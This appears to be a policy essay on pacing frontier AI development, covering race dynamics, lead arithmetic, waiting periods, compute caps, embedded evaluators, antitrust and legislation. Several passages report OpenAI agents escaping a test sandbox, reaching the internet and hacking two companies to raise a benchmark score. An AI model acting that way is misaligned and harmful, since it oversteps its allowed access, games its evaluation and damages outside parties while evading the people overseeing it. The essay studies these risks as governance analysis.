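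Tests before release come too late to prevent this damage. By then, the model may have spent weeks writing code for its successor, producing its training data or grading its answers. If the tests find that the model misleads its users, the company can delay the release, but it also has to work out which parts of the successor the faulty model affected. AI writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, so this could mean rechecking most of several weeks' work. The company might have time for that in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the successor could already be building the next model.

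Developers have trouble seeing what their rivals have built but not yet deployed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that would both lose everything in a disaster, and find that fear of the disaster can sometimes lead them to slow down without a government telling them to. Slowing down gets harder when each firm can hide new capabilities until deployment. The longer a firm can keep them hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices and responds.

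An AI system can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did in 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

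Internal use can also make a model safer. A company's staff can find faults before customers do, and safety researchers need access to new models to study them. A developer could get many of these benefits by first giving the model only to its safety team, and letting the model work on its successors after the tests are done.

### Shortened tests and looser rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that OpenAI had spent six months evaluating it, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation can speed up tests that people already know how to write, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody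 has thought to look for.

Safety documentation has also come late. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it roughly three weeks later. Google may have done the tests before release, but outsiders couldn't check them before people began using the model.

Some companies' safety rules now account for competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models whenever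 its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

One reasonable argument for such clauses is that once a dangerous system is available, a second one like it adds less danger. But if every company has a similar clause, one careless release could allow all the others to loosen their rules. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of process, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach an equilibrium that may be very dangerous.

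A company can also publish a safety assessment that doesn't justify its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic reported very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR later found at Anthropic.

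METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because of the later evidence mentioned in the previous section. But by the time it published its review, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months and Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview. METR didn't blame the report's weaknesses on competition.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Competition can also reward caution, because customers don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files. Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes. These incentives work best for faults that show up quickly and have an obvious victim. They are weaker when a flaw passes unnoticed from one model to the next, because people outside the company may never learn where it began. A company also can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

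Amodei's case for competition relies more on talented staff. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and the market pushes others to copy it. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

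This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and many of those researchers care about safety. But the account comes from the head of the company that benefits most from it, and it includes no figures. The mechanism should work best for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing a risk report. Candidates are less likely to know whether a company spent five days or fifty testing a model before using it internally.

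Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He concedes that a company does more to improve its rivals' safety practices when it is in the lead, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. A developer could therefore improve everyone's safety practices while leaving less time to carry them out.

Some critics doubt that the commitment to caution would survive a conflict with business interests. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them as soon as they got in its way. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't think Anthropic's earlier appeal for a way to slow or pause AI is genuine. But self-interest alone is a poor reason to dismiss a proposal, because a company can benefit from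 a rule that also makes everyone safer. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this description in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing increases the risks to the racer, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer.

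Who is right can depend on a small change in the payoffs. Suppose each side gets 3 if both are careful, 1 if both race, and 0 if it is careful while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, each side should race whatever the other does. But if racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its AI, each side should be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be careful.

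In the second case, talk of a race can help cause one. If officials and executives keep saying that the other side will never slow down, they can push that estimate below 50 percent, and both sides will race even though both would prefer not to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if all his rivals joined it. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. If they meant it, their companies are closer to the second case than to the first.

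But a developer that thinks the danger is small may value racing alone at 4, and its rivals would then be right to expect it to race. Softer language alone would also do little to change their expectations while everyone can see how many data centres the others are building.

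## Can one developer slow down on its own?

A developer can slow down alone without being overtaken until its lead runs out. Suppose its nearest rival needs three months to reach the developer's current level. If the developer stops, the rival catches up in three months. If it works at half the rival's speed, it stays ahead for six months, and at 90 percent of the rival's speed, it stays ahead for two and a half years. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − f) months, where f is the developer's speed divided by its rival's.

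A company can therefore use its lead for one long safety stop or many short delays. Each month of delay uses up a month of the lead, which the company can regain only by later moving faster than its rival. The shortest full cycle of testing, retraining and outside review takes six to nine weeks. If all capability work stopped during each cycle, a three-month lead would allow one or two cycles.

### How acceleration changes the sum

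Acceleration can make this budget bigger or smaller, depending on who accelerates. If the leader doubles its pace and its rival doesn't, the leader can gain a month of lead for every month it works, or pause half the time and keep its current lead. If only the rival doubles its pace, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks.

If both companies follow the same accelerating path three months apart, the lead stays at three months, but the leader has more models to examine in that time. In the earlier example, where each generation of models arrived 30 percent sooner than the last, three months was a quarter of the first interval between generations, but the last five generations all arrived within six months. Stopping for six weeks to examine each of those five would take 30 weeks. The leader is only 13 weeks ahead, so it could properly examine just two of them before losing its lead.

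### How large the leads are

Leads among the top developers are short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a record 174 points on its public index, five more than the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points looks like a lead of about four months. But eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied it.

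OpenAI can't have built that model in eight days. Converting a gap in scores into months shows how far apart two released models are, but a rival may already be training a better one. A company that plans to use its lead for safety work therefore has to guess how long that lead is.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. So if a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, people may be able to download a model with a similar ability only three to seven months later, whatever the closed model's developer does.

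### OpenAI's pause after the July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which led to one of the clearest cases of a top developer slowing down. The hack surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Axios reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

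News reports differ on how much training OpenAI paused. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety, while *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a pause in only some runs. A Russian technology writer gives the most specific figures. *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the training of its strongest models for two weeks and added 20 percent to its computing costs for oversight.

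The oversight could delay OpenAI more than the pause did. Suppose a training run normally takes 90 days, and monitoring needs 20 units of compute for every 100 used in training. On the same chips, the run would take 108 days. The extra 18 days would recur on every run, whereas the pause added at most 14 days. OpenAI can make up some of this time by buying more chips.

The slowdown doesn't seem to have reduced OpenAI's other research much. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, and researchers' use of AI kept growing quickly. By November the company had a model that tied for first place. So a top developer could slow its largest training runs for two weeks without falling behind. This is little evidence of whether it could do the same for six months, or whether it would slow down before an attack rather than after one.

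Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were "a good first step". He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had chosen a different kind of restraint in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model had found security flaws, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

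Anthropic gave defenders nine more weeks by forgoing general sales for that time. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But Anthropic's own researchers had access to Mythos Preview throughout. A limited release does little to slow self-improvement, because a company can lose much of its commercial lead this way while keeping nearly all of its research lead.

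Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. The same would apply to this pause. Customers would have to wait, but the models could still help to build their successors.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

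Anthropic also has a written rule about automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold that the company can reach in either of two ways:

- **Replacement:** its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the old rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

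The "old rate" is either the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the best pace it kept up over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, whichever is faster. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year for the rate to double.

For months, it was unclear whether Anthropic had reached this point. METR thought the July models might already be past the threshold but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that those models had not crossed it. Cotra, who read only the public version of METR's assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Brinsa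 quotes Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. A document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

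Counting expected progress makes sense because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic's forecasts for its future models are among the things it had METR leave out.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a good deal of work. It plans to:

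- attempt ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test systematically how its models behave, including by examining their internal workings;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined;
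- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one outside expert.

None of these items requires the company to stop training. The policy recommends more for the industry as a whole, such as a strong argument that nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals, even by accident. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

The policy does promise a delay, but explicitly ties it to Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such evidence would be hard to find when a rival can match a record-breaking model within eight days. Anthropic says it would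 strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

### The 14-day wait

In November, Anthropic took two steps its policy did not require. One was the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help make its successors more capable. Amodei called the wait "a first small step" and an experiment.

Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before AI becomes too powerful for Anthropic to stop, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total. If each wait lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the total would be 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks that six generations may be a gross overestimate.

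These totals are upper limits, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. Suppose the new model would make research 20 percent faster. The old model would do in 14 days what the new one would do in about 11.7, so a 14-day wait delays the next generation by only about 2.3 days. In general, a wait of W days delays the next generation by W × (1 − 1/g) days, where g is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one.

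| Wait for each model | Delay over six generations if research stops during the wait | If each new model doubles research speed | If each makes research 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

The real delay could be shorter still. Staff can prepare experiments during the wait and start them all on the fifteenth day. If the next training run is already under way, the wait may delay very little. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities, and many cases will be borderline.

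A fixed wait matters more as a takeoff gets faster. If no model may help build its successor until 14 days after its own training, there can be at most 26 generations in a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, there could be only four to six. A minimum wait also rules out growth that runs away to infinity. But 26 generations in a year would still be far more than anyone could examine, and the limit would apply only to Anthropic.

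### The six-week training delay

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

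This is a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait. Six weeks is three times as long as OpenAI's slowdown in August, and Anthropic chose it without an attack to respond to. At its recent pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in 12 weeks before October 2025.

But Anthropic won't lose all of that progress. Researchers can keep improving existing models and looking for better algorithms, perhaps on the chips that the delayed run would have used. Anything they discover by January can go into the new model, so it should be somewhat better than one started in November. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway, since training runs can slip for ordinary reasons such as late chips. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access, could check by looking at the original schedule.

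Money probably doesn't limit how long the delay can last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share-sale documents, found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The sale in November then raised another $81 billion. Anthropic could easily pay its staff through a much longer stop, but it would find it harder to meet roughly $800 billion of computing commitments if customers moved to a rival with a better model. In the filing, Anthropic says its business will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

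Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to control the pace of frontier development except admit embedded evaluators. The November steps show that it will do slightly more.

### Stop alone, or start small?

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Häggström likened it to braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever their competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

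Häggström is right that the wait adds very little time, and his figure of 84 days is on the high side. But the delay might also be short if one developer stopped on its own. If the leading developer stopped for good, the world's most advanced AI would be delayed only by the length of that developer's lead, which in November was about a week, measured by publicly released models. The delay could be somewhat longer, because the remaining companies would feel less pressure and have one fewer rival to learn from.

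Anthropic argues in its policy that a company that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The second half of SURA gives the better argument for stopping alone. If one of the world's most valuable AI companies gave up its main business because it thought the work was too dangerous, governments would find that very hard to ignore. A two-week wait would not have that effect. But we can only guess how governments would respond, and the company could make this sacrifice only once.

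The case for a small step is that it lets a company test whether a waiting period works. Staff have to learn how to keep a new model out of one kind of research while using it for others, and the company can measure what it loses by doing so. Rivals and lawmakers would then find it harder to dismiss longer waits as impractical. But this could start one of Amodei's races to the top only if Anthropic published what it learned, including any faults it found during the 14 days.

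Even so, Anthropic could probably tolerate a longer wait than it has offered. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, waiting 60 days instead of 14 delays the next generation by about eight more days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the extra delay is 23 days, which is a lot for a company with a lead of a few weeks.

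## Can competing companies slow down together?

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but companies that all slow down equally keep their relative positions and can continue slowly until someone outside the group catches up. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). With a lead of six to twelve months, the American companies could all work at half speed for one to two years before Chinese developers, moving at the old American pace, caught up.

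An agreement like this needs a shared rule, a way to check that companies follow it, and a penalty for those that don't. The less likely cheaters are to be caught, the larger the penalty has to be. In the earlier example where racing alone was worth 4, each side gained 1 more by racing than by being careful, whatever its rival did. Caution would therefore be the better choice if the expected penalty for racing were more than 1. The penalty itself has to be more than 2 if auditors catch half of all cheats, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten.

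### From a pause to "pacing"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause, but nobody had a system for verifying one.

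Later proposals made a pause conditional on evidence of danger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop some of its work, and that other developers should stop related work until they have adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It was harder to agree on which test results should trigger a pause.

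In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they didn't want a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*

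The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. On the day of publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Musk's company, SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

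Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, thought the statement was progress but too soft. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

That is probably right, and it limits what we can infer from the signatures, because people who disagree completely about when to slow down could all sign a request for tools. The statement is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that their companies would accept any particular limit.

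The lawmakers behind the AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California soon called on the companies to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. But in November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing would actually involve.

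### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law to put much of this into practice. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it had five principles:

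1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
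5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The framework Amodei published in June included mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November version went further by covering what companies do with a model before they release it, which is when self-improvement happens.

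Only the fourth principle, the waiting period, would slow companies down automatically. The power to block models and the capability thresholds would slow them only if someone decided that a model was too dangerous or its safeguards too weak. Lifland supports letting the government block models, but thinks contested judgement calls will be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. METR's finding that an Anthropic risk report did not support its own conclusion shows how hard such judgements can be, and a waiting period requires fewer of them.

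### How the waiting period would work

Amodei suggests that a company that develops a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company could still test the model and use it for safety work, and its researchers could keep using the previous model.

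The proposal leaves many details open. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, works out a stricter version. The company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over, though it could keep training the model. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident.

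The author decided against also blocking further training, because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They could also accumulate better algorithms during the delay and then use them all at once.

### Following the rule in form only

A company could stay below the trigger by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the rule covers any model that gains more than five points on a capability index, and a company gains four points each month. If the rule compares each model with the one just before it, the company never has to wait, even though it gains 48 points in a year. The LessWrong proposal prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second month's model would then trigger the rule, because it would be eight points above that earlier model.

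The permitted uses give companies another way around the rule. A new model might build a tool for studying deception that also makes training more efficient, or write data labeled as safety data that also makes its successor better at programming. A company could also train the old model on the new one's answers and let the old model do the research. To prevent this, a law would have to cover what the new model produces as well as the model itself.

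When the wait starts also matters. If it started when a company filed an early version, the company could spend the 60 days improving the model and then use a much better one immediately. Starting the wait when the model last changed would prevent this, but even a small safety fix could restart it. Developers might put off such fixes unless the rule exempted small safety fixes.

Finally, a company could break the rule on computers that nobody is watching. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research requires companies to report how they use their chips and auditors to verify the reports. This includes waiting periods, even though a rule that sets one doesn't mention chips.

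### How much time it would buy

As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, research would continue with the previous model, so even full compliance would cause only a limited delay. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by about three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement.

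Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and got a similar answer for superintelligence. Both estimates come from one model, which did not predict how much AI was speeding up research by late 2026, so their agreement shouldn't reassure us much.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. Each day of a 14-day wait gives a longer delay, about 2.6 days, so the benefit per day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer, and the wait needed for a one-year delay may be more than 174 days.

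*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a much longer lag, with companies allowed to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that companies make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. He fears that companies will otherwise keep their best models to themselves, so that neither the public nor the government sees what is coming. He also argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't trust that model to build the next one.

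Public use would produce the kind of evidence METR relied on when it judged Claude Opus 4.6 after release. But Patel's argument works better for misalignment than for misuse. A model might be honest and obedient but still help a stranger make a weapon. A company could reasonably withhold such a model from the public and let its own staff use it under supervision. Under Patel's rule, the company would have to solve the misuse problem first, which would slow self-improvement but could also tempt the company to release the model too early.

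### Limiting research compute

A government could instead limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts this share from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, so it could earn more while it slows down. Safety research and safeguards also get more computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

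Companies would have a strong reason to label capability research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen admit that their basic auditing method could not withstand determined cheating. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

A percentage cap also weakens as a company buys chips. A company that cut its research share from 64 to 15 percent would regain its old amount of research compute once it had 4.3 times as many chips. A waiting period doesn't weaken this way, and it slows a company more when each new model speeds up research more. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends using both, since the cap works immediately and the wait has longer-term benefits.

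### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could check many of these rules from inside the company. In Amodei's plan, evaluators have roughly the same access as employees. They verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. The plan is based on banking, where some government supervisors work inside the banks.

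Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

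These evaluators can find and report a problem, but they cannot stop a training run. There are also only six of them, and Anthropic had about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July, or more than 900 per evaluator. They will have to rely on samples, automated searches and staff who come to them with concerns.

Karpf doubts that evaluators whom a company has invited in can be independent. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. These evaluators have no such backing. Karpf also notes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's funders match the company's salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen,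 the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, so it has some independence as an auditor. But it could do nothing when Anthropic redacted most of its key evidence. Amodei's November proposal to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement addresses Karpf's point about government backing. A law would still have to specify who pays the evaluators and what they may publish, and perhaps stop them from taking jobs at the companies they inspect.

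### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay better models could closely resemble that, even if every company joined for safety reasons. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The first lawsuit came nine days after that essay. The plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Several of the companies' leaders had publicly supported Amodei's proposal, which is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But the lawsuit gives companies another reason to avoid discussing such an agreement.

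AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration is accusing the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

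Lawyers disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to several contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One option was that existing law can already be used to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues similarly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

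The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do. They can share a test for deception without restricting what anyone sells, but agreeing on release dates is a restriction. The parts of a joint plan that would do most to slow progress are therefore the hardest to defend in court. A law would avoid this problem because companies could follow the same rule without making a deal with each other. But legislation "moves very slowly", as Amodei wrote in the June essay that Axios reported on.

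### The White House Accord and state laws

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

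State laws are binding but mostly concern disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements. New York's law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain much by breaking the rules.

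On 8 December, California senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would directly limit the speed of AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period before developers can use a new model to automate frontier research. During the wait, they could still train, test or sell the model, or use it for safety and security. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

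| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
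| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| California SB 27 | Bill; would apply from April 2027 | Research compute cap and waiting period | Yes |
| Amodei's federal proposal | Outline | Testing, evaluators, waiting period, capability thresholds | Yes |

The measures already agreed could still slow a company indirectly, for example if auditors found a problem that took months to fix. They also build some of the expertise that a speed limit would require. But a company could meet every requirement in the first four rows and still improve its models as fast as it liked.

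### Who should set the pace?

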